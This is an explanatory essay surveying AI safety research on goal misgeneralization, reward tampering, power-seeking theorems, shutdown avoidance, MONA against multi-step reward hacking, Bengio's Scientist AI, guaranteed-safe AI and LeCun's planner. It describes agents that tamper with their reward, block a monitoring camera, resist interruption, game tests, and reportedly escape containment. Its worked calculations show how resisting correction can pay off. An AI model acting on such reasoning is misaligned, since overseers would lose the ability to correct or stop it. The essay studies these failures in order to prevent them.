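Brown and Young then built a method for predicting the preferences. It represents an agent by a few numbers that measure how strongly particular features attract it, and simulates how training would change them. The predictions were accurate even for types of training history that the researchers had not used to fit the method. That is encouraging for developers who train language models in several stages. But the researchers already knew that colour and shape were the features that mattered, and nobody has a list of the features that matter for a language model.

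### Training for the right goal

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over all levels, so an agent can still do badly on rare ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers instead minimizing the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets.

Suppose an agent always runs right and misses the coin in the 1% of levels where it isn't at the end. Its average return is only 1% below the best possible, and imperfect training may never close a gap that small. But its regret on those levels is the full value of the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes average return, but not training that approximately achieves minimax regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels,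 though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy. These methods can help only if the level generator sometimes moves the coin.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan by setting themselves intermediate targets. Such an agent may propose a target that doesn't exist or that it can't reach. The paper proposes training a component that estimates whether each target is feasible and rejects those that aren't, which should also reduce goal misgeneralization. The argument is reasonable, but an agent can also pursue a target that is feasible but wrong, such as the end wall in CoinRun.

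In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent looked at 50 new levels without receiving any reward and formed two guesses about what it had been rewarded for, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. A person could then pick the right guess from a pair of pictures. After more training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it pursued the average of both guesses. The result is hard to check because the researchers' company keeps the algorithm secret. The approach also requires access to the new situation before the agent has to act in it.

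### The box and the camera

All these agents pursued something that was correlated with reward in training. A more capable agent might pursue the reward signal itself, which would give it a motive for reward tampering, meaning interference with the process that produces the reward. The boat in CoastRunners was not tampering in this sense, because it exploited a badly chosen score without changing how the game calculated it.

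In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this even if the reward were perfect. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the example leaves out the problem of specifying what people want.

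The agent has to work out whether its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Its past experience fits both hypotheses equally well, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will drop the box hypothesis and start planning to control what the camera sees.

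Cohen and Hutter's own short article, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, continues from there to human extinction. The whole argument assumes that

1. the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the source of its reward;
2. it plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth the cost;
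3. it doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis;
4. testing is cheap;
5. it is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over its reward;
6. a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control.

The agent has more reason to test the camera hypothesis the further ahead it plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a 1% probability, and preparing the paper reduces its reward by 0.1 points. If the camera hypothesis is true, a paper with a 1 on it adds 0.4 points at every step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × the effective horizon, which is 0.04 points for a horizon of 10 and 4 points for a horizon of 1,000. The test is therefore worthwhile only for the agent with the longer horizon.

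The piece of paper is harmless, but the agent's efforts to protect its reward are dangerous. Cohen points out that people would switch off an agent that was obviously fooling its camera, so it would have to make sure they couldn't. Even then, it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or other accidents. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is a tiny improvement, but an agent that pursues only reward has no reason to forgo it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would leave no energy for people to live on.

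Cohen describes cases where the argument's assumptions fail. A chess program would be heavily biased towards the simple hypothesis that it gets rewards for winning. The alternative is that a computer on a planet called Earth is scoring its games and that someone could tamper with it. This hypothesis is so much more complicated that the program would never test it. The bias weakens when an agent's work already requires it to understand computers and cameras. Cohen has also designed an agent that doesn't test hypotheses in the rational way the argument assumes, but he says ordinary progress is unlikely to produce one by accident.

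One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this would still fit a slightly longer hypothesis, in which the reward equals whatever the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. He acknowledged that enough such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see people study this.

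### Whether agents seek reward at all

All six assumptions presuppose that a reward-trained agent will try to get reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejects this premise with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target."

On Turner's view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Take an agent that gets a reward, at the press of a button, whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network has mostly been processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens its responses to those. The agent may later learn that the button delivers the reward, but this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button. If anything, it has a motive not to. Pressing would train it to care about the button, and an agent that aims at tidy rooms can predict that this would lead to fewer tidy rooms. (Turner passes on a colleague's remark that the agent might still seize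 the button to protect its present goals, which its operators would hardly find reassuring.)

Turner argues that an agent can get a lot of reward in training without seeking it, because training selects for agents that seek anything that always goes along with the reward as strongly as for agents that seek the reward itself. CoinRun is an example. Similarly, if the goal is the only red object in sight, an agent that goes for red things will do as well as one that goes for reward.

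Cohen would reply that habits like these aren't enough for difficult work. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to discover in its first few attempts at each game what earns reward, and then pursue that. Fixed responses to rubbish and bins would be useless, but an agent that represents "whatever gives reward" as its goal could cope with every game. The disagreement is therefore partly about which agents people will build. Turner's argument addresses model-free training with methods like PPO, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would take control of its reward.

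Other researchers dispute how broadly Turner's argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. Turner has since weakened his claim for language models. In 2025 he wrote that he had not appreciated how internet text could lead a model to think about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts like any others.

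Byrnes expects a reward-trained agent to develop at most a weak drive for reward, which competes with its other desires, rather than a strong drive that leaves room for nothing else. One reason is that if credit goes mainly to what happened just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it. Another is "finders keepers", meaning that whatever gets the credit first tends to keep it. A child learns that sweets are good long before learning about the brain signals they cause, and by then the sweets already have the credit. Byrnes still thinks it unwise to control a robot with a reward button, because the robot "might or might not" want to grab the button.

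### Judging plans by present values

Designers can also try to remove the motive for tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward process. One solution is current-RF (reward function) optimization, in which the agent judges every imagined future by the reward function it has now, even if that function would have changed by then. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain this solution for a wider audience in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

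Suppose a delivery robot can either deliver two parcels for 20 points or rewrite its reward code to give itself 1,000 points for standing still. If it maximizes the reward it expects to receive, it will rewrite the code. But if it scores both plans with its current reward code, it will deliver the parcels, because the second plan delivers none and scores zero.

This protects the reward code but not the information the code uses. In Cohen's example, the current code rewards a high number in the camera's picture, so a plan to hold up a piece of paper with a high number on it scores very well. The method therefore needs a reward function that depends on the world itself rather than the camera's picture, and writing one is the difficulty the magic box was supposed to remove.

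Byrnes told Demski that the planner in his own account has a similar safeguard. It judges imagined futures by its current value function, so it will seek the reward signal only if training has led it to value that signal. But unlike the robot with fixed code, this planner judges by learned values, which are subject to all the errors on Byrnes's list.

### Evidence on reward-seeking

The CoinRun result is consistent with Turner's view, since the agent kept doing what used to accompany reward after the reward had moved elsewhere. It is also consistent with an agent that sought reward and wrongly expected to find it at the end of the level. Turning back when no reward came might have revealed such an agent, but the CoinRun agent couldn't do this because its network had no memory of earlier frames and didn't learn during the test. It therefore couldn't form or test a hypothesis about its reward,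 and the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can.

The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained is closer to what Cohen describes, because it often stated in its reasoning that the programs it submitted were wrong. That looks more like pursuing the score than the task. It also fits Turner's later view of language models, which have already learned a lot about tests and scores before reward training starts. However, the model only had to find answers that passed the tests. It didn't take control of the tests, and ordinary reinforcement of successful tricks could explain its behaviour without any general aim of getting reward.

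Neither experiment involves an agent as capable as Cohen's argument requires. Cohen called such agents hypothetical in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* and said there was still plenty of time before they became a reality. A more decisive experiment would use an agent that plans and keeps learning, let it discover a way to get its reward without doing its task, and observe whether it did so.

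What an agent with a world model ends up pursuing probably depends on how it represents reward. If an agent that plans with predicted rewards, as MuZero does, discovered by chance how to tamper with its reward and kept learning from the results, its model would come to predict high rewards for tampering, and the agent would plan to tamper more. If its designers had frozen the reward predictor beforehand, the agent would keep pursuing whatever the predictor had learned to recognise. Freezing the predictor would keep the agent from pursuing a reward button that it first discovered after training, but if the predictor had learned to recognise the end wall instead of the coin, the agent would keep going to the wall.

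## Whether such agents can be predicted, corrected and kept within bounds

An agent that runs to the wrong wall does little harm if its designers can stop and retrain it. Byrnes expects a capable planner to have a motive to prevent them from doing so, and a small calculation shows how such a motive could arise.

### Why an agent might prevent an interruption

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, and there is a 40% chance that somebody will interrupt it first. If it carries on, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. It can also take an action that loses it 1 point but prevents any interruption, which raises the expected value to 10 − 1 = 9. A robot that maximises expected value will take that action, even though its goal has nothing to do with interruptions or its own survival.

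In general, the action is worth taking if the chance of interruption times the value of the goal is greater than the points lost by taking it. Here the expected gain is 4 points and the loss is 1. If the chance of interruption were 5%, the expected gain would be only 0.5 points and the robot would not take the action. An agent therefore has a stronger incentive to prevent interruptions when people need to stop it more often.

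A real agent faces this choice only if it plans far enough ahead. If the goal is 30 steps away and the agent has to give up reward now, the gain of 4 points shrinks to 0.17 at γ = 0.9 and the action isn't worth taking, but at γ = 0.99 the gain is still 2.96. The agent's world model also has to include the interruption and its effect on the goal. That is unlikely if nobody interrupted the agent in training, unless it learned about switches some other way, as a language model does from text. Finally, the agent needs an action that it knows would prevent the interruption, unlike a Go program, which can only place stones.

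The interruption also has to count as a loss. If the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, an interruption is evidence that the owner wants something else, and finishing the job may no longer be worth 10 points. Designers could also compensate the robot with k points for each interruption. Not interfering is then worth 6 + 0.4k points, which exceeds the 9 points from preventing the interruption if k is above 7.5. But if k is above 10, the robot gets more from an interruption than from reaching its goal, and it may try to provoke one. If preventing the interruption took away only 0.1 points, k would have to lie between 9.75 and 10. The designers would need to know quite precisely how many points the robot expects from every job.

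### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculation didn't depend on what the goal was, so similar reasoning should apply to many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. (Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that reward is not the optimization target.) They studied what the best possible policy would do under a wide range of reward functions, in environments with a finite number of states.

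They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from state s under the reward function R, and the formula averages over many reward functions. It subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an amount per step.

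If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off robot that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2. A robot that can either stay in its state or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The proofs work by counting reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, there are six possible reward functions, and death scores highest in only two of them. In a game with thousands of possible endings, immediate death scores highest in a tiny share of the reward functions.

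Turner and colleagues apply the same counting to shutdown, which they represent as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in other states, then under most reward functions the policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future avoid shutdown. They conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The same mathematics also implies that a robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

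"Most" here means most ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states. Designers don't choose among these assignments at random, and some assignments give the highest reward to the off state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

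### From optimal policies to trained ones

A bigger limitation is that the theorems concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces in complicated environments. The CoinRun agent was far from optimal once the coin moved. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalise. In a footnote to the later paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely, since training an agent with reward doesn't ensure that it pursues reward in new situations.

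Researchers have tried to close this gap in several ways. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies that fall short of the optimum by at most a fixed margin. Turner and Tadepalli drop optimality and require only that a decision procedure be "retargetable". Roughly, this means that any setting that makes it choose death can be rearranged into one that makes it choose survival. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses death only for 1. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable.

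"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, which is plausible, since developers want methods that work for any task. But a procedure that picks an ending at random also counts as retargetable. In a game with three endings, one of which is being caught by a ghost, it avoids the ghost two times in three without planning or wanting anything. If it gave up a point to prevent an interruption, that would not be because it expected to gain by it. The paper's theorem therefore covers far more agents than the original theorem, but it gives less reason to think that any one of them would resist correction.

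In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the set of all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. For CoinRun, this set would include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and must then choose, in a new situation, between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. They prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown. This describes trained agents much more closely, but the proof needs simplifying assumptions and doesn't apply to an agent that has learned only habits and has no goal.

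Knowing that power is useful for most goals may not help anyone predict what an agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others. It argues that predictions are likely to be better when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, AI systems resisted shutdown when they had not finished their objectives (cited in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). This looks like the interruption example, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. Bengio and colleagues note that models that learn from human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

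### Reading the plan before the agent acts

A world model can also make an agent easier to oversee. A supervisor who could inspect the courtyard planner's calculations would find the route through the gate, with its predicted return of 7, before the robot moved. She could then forbid that route or check whether the model predicts anything about sheep. Watching the robot's behavior alone would give her little warning. A robot that has only a table of habits doesn't compute a route in advance, so she couldn't inspect its plans this way.

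*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two ways of predicting what an agent will do next. It tests both on agents that plan explicitly (as MuZero does), agents that plan implicitly (as the Sokoban-playing DRC does) and agents that don't plan. The first method uses the agent's internal computations, which are its explicit plan if it has one and otherwise the activity of its artificial neurons. The second runs the agent inside a learned world model and observes what it does there.

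The explicit planners' plans were significantly more informative than the other agents' neural activity. This is direct evidence that planning with a world model doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to predict, at least for an observer who can see the plan.

Predicting actions by simulation also depended more on the quality of the learned world model than predicting them from plans did. This is because a simulated agent reacts to what happens in the simulation, so an early error in the simulation puts it in a situation the real agent never meets. A plan is part of the calculation that selects the agent's actions, so it can show what the agent will do even if the agent is wrong about what will happen. When Chung and colleagues predicted events instead of actions, the comparison gave mixed results.

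A supervisor who accurately reads an agent's plan can predict its action and still be wrong about the result. If the agent in Doom had planned its moves, its plan would have shown which way it was about to step and a fireball about to vanish. The supervisor would have predicted the step correctly but expected the fireball to vanish, unless she knew that fireballs in Doom don't vanish like that.

A person supervising the agent may not be able to see the results it predicts. MuZero's plan lists actions she can read, but its predictions of their results aren't readable. Dreamer 4 can show its predictions as pictures, but it doesn't plan before each action, so she has no plan to check beforehand.

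Agents without an explicit plan may be less opaque than the 2024 comparison suggests. Researchers have since decoded and edited the plans inside Sokoban-playing agents, using probes designed to find routes on the board. Part of the explicit planners' advantage may therefore come from their plans being easier to find.

Supervisors should also be careful about penalising an agent for a plan they dislike. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a monitor's objections reduce an agent's reward, ordinary training may teach the agent to satisfy the monitor without giving up the behaviour. The paper compares a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

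### Short horizons and approval in advance

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), that doesn't depend on detecting bad behaviour. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes a step that earns little reward by itself so that a later step earns more.

Ordinary training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with

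immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to give it without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to carry out long tasks, but the foresight comes from the overseer. In the interruption example, a MONA robot would lose 1 point for preventing the interruption and get no credit for the 10 points it later earned, so it would have no reason to do it unless the overseer approved.

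Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its future states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present situation, its immediate reward and the approval for its current action. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

They tested the method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of those ten tests it passed. Suppose the problem is to recognise prime numbers. If all ten tests use primes, each test can be correct, and a program that always answers "yes" will pass them all.

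With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests of this kind. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model received exactly the same scores, except that success with the program earned no credit for the earlier choice of tests. Its measured reward was lower and its programs were better. (The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve, which makes the set-up somewhat artificial.)

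Another test of MONA used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. With invented step counts of 10 for delivering one box and 25 for blocking the camera and delivering two, the strategies score 0.90 and 1.75. Ordinary training leads the agent to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no credit for the box delivered later.

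In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast using the original team's released data, then tried a more realistic source of approval. In the original experiment, approval came from a calculation that had the intended behaviour built in. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating.

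| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent in the last row doesn't cheat, but it seldom does its job either. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the 0% cheating rate is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

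Approval doesn't have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the ideal approval in the grid, they could still find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do its job and too short for it to learn to cheat. But approval must not depend on results. In another experiment, they set approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome, and multi-step reward hacking came back.

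This restriction is also the method's main drawback. An overseer who has to judge actions in advance would probably have rejected move 37, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. And it removes only the incentive that reward training creates, so a language model that already tends to cheat could continue to do so. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems. They think monitoring and repairs should come first, but expect these measures to become inadequate as agents get more capable.

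### A predictor without goals

MONA still uses an agent but limits how far ahead it looks. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, would start with a system that has no goals. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* cites incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Bengio and colleagues attribute this behaviour to how developers train models, first to imitate people, who have their own drives, and then to produce outputs that evaluators like.

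*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced Bengio's alternative, the Scientist AI, which is built around a world model that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

1. Software labels the training data so that "somebody claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". A character's threat in a novel becomes a fact about what somebody wrote, which the system has to explain and not imitate.
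2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability of one statement given others. Its training depends only on the fixed data and its starting assumptions, and never on what happened after somebody used one of its answers.
3. Separate code, which people can audit, decides what to do with the answers. Before it releases one, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of specified harms, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

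Suppose the predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of harm if the system stays silent and a 1% chance if it answers. The odds of harm are then about ten times higher if it answers, a rise of 2.3 on the logarithmic scale that Bengio and colleagues use. If the limit on that rise were 1, the system would stay silent.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor itself would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way over many questions. In their view, only a tiny share of possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. Given this and some assumptions about how training behaves, they prove that training has only a small chance of producing such a predictor.

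Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect dangerous predictors to be rare, but their proof assumes this rarity and depends heavily on it. If a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of getting all of them would be one in 10²⁰. But the chance might be as high as 10% if a single misconception could produce all 20. The proof also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

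A predictor with no goals can still influence the world, because some predictions affect what they predict. If a trusted system announces a 5% chance of a bank run, savers may stay calm, and if it announces 90%, they may panic, so either prediction could prove right. A system rewarded for accuracy after the event could learn to favour whichever announcement was easier to fulfil. The Scientist AI instead treats its announcement as fixed from outside and predicts what would follow. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that this gives the predictor a unique answer. If several announcements would each prove themselves right, the auditable code chooses between them and is supposed to follow rules that people wrote in advance.

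The design only predicts, so it can't carry a parcel unless somebody adds a component that chooses what to do. That component could exploit the predictor's errors, as planners exploit errors in their world models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, although LawZero's current research is heading towards such systems. The paper also claims that accuracy and safety don't trade off against each other. This remains theoretical, since LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions but reports no results, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve without providing a finished algorithm.

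### Proving that a plan is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting a system act only after its actions have been proved safe. They describe a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For sufficiently capable or critical systems, they would put the burden of proof on the developer, as safety standards for critical infrastructure already do.

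For the delivery robot, the specification might require that the chance of letting the sheep out stay below 0.1%. The verifier would check each route against the model and approve only those that met this limit. A valid proof covers every outcome the model allows, including ones that a few simulated trips would miss. By searching through more plans, a planner might find a harmful one that a rough estimate rates as safe, but it couldn't find one that has a valid proof and still exceeds the limit in the model.

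But the proof applies only to the model, which may be wrong about the real world. Suppose that at each step the model assigns up to 1% of the probability to the wrong next states, and that the verifier has proved a 0.1% limit on harm for a three-step route. The true chance of harm could be as high as 0.1% + 3 × 1% = 3.1%. Over 100 steps, the same error could add up to 100%, which would make the guarantee worthless. Keeping the total near 1% would require an error of about 0.01% per step. As with the safe horizon for planning, nobody can confirm such accuracy in places where the robot has never been.

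Like a reward, the specification can leave out something that matters. If it mentions the sheep but not the flowers, the verifier will approve the route across the flowerbed. Its advantage is that it only needs to rule out unacceptable outcomes, without ranking all the others. The drawback is that the robot can't take any action that nobody can verify, including many safe ones. The approach therefore suits a power grid, where engineers already have good models and written limits, much better than a household assistant. The 2024 work sets out a framework and argues that further research could plausibly make it practical, but it doesn't demonstrate a guaranteed-safe general agent.

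### Goals written into the planner

LeCun's plan also relies on a world model, but he puts safety into the planner's objectives. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, combines a "configurable predictive world model" with behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation (abstract, quoted in *On A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence by Yann LeCun*, 2025). This motivation comes from costs built into the agent, not from a bonus for novelty.

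An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the cost. The cost module consists of the Intrinsic Cost, which designers write and training cannot change, and a critic, which learns to predict the Intrinsic Cost further into the future, much as a value function predicts reward.

Designers could address the interruption example by adding a penalty of k points for preventing an interruption. Preventing one is then worth 9 − k, so the robot will not do it if k is more than 3. For a goal worth 100 points, though, k would have to exceed 39. A fixed penalty that works for small jobs can therefore fail for important ones, unless the designers make it an absolute limit. The penalty must also cover every way of preventing an interruption, including ones that only the planner has found.

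Byrnes makes a broader criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun presents the architecture as a path to AI that is controllable, kind and empathetic. Byrnes thinks it might lead there, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on the Intrinsic Cost, a module that works roughly like innate drives in people, such as the drive to avoid pain. Code that assigns a cost to a low battery or a hard collision is fairly easy to write, but nobody knows how to write code that recognises unkindness in a world model whose concepts the agent has learned.

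A second difficulty is that the critic learns from experience and can learn the wrong thing, even if the designers get the Intrinsic Cost right. The planner relies on the critic's estimates for anything beyond the few steps it simulates. The critic could learn to predict a low cost for reaching the end wall instead of the coin, much as the CoinRun agent's value function learned to assign a high value to the wall. The fixed Intrinsic Cost would still be right, but it would correct the critic only after the agent had gone to the wrong place.

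LeCun regards safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft or cars safe, in which designers improve the parts and test them until the whole is reliable. Byrnes objects that one of the parts doesn't exist yet. The comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from failures and change the next version. That assumption is reasonable for a household robot that drops plates, but less so for a planner capable enough to cause a disaster on its first failure or to stop engineers from making the change.

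*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes's criticism by suggesting changes to the architecture that might solve the problems he identified. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody builds it, as practice for when people have to find flaws in safety proposals written by AI.
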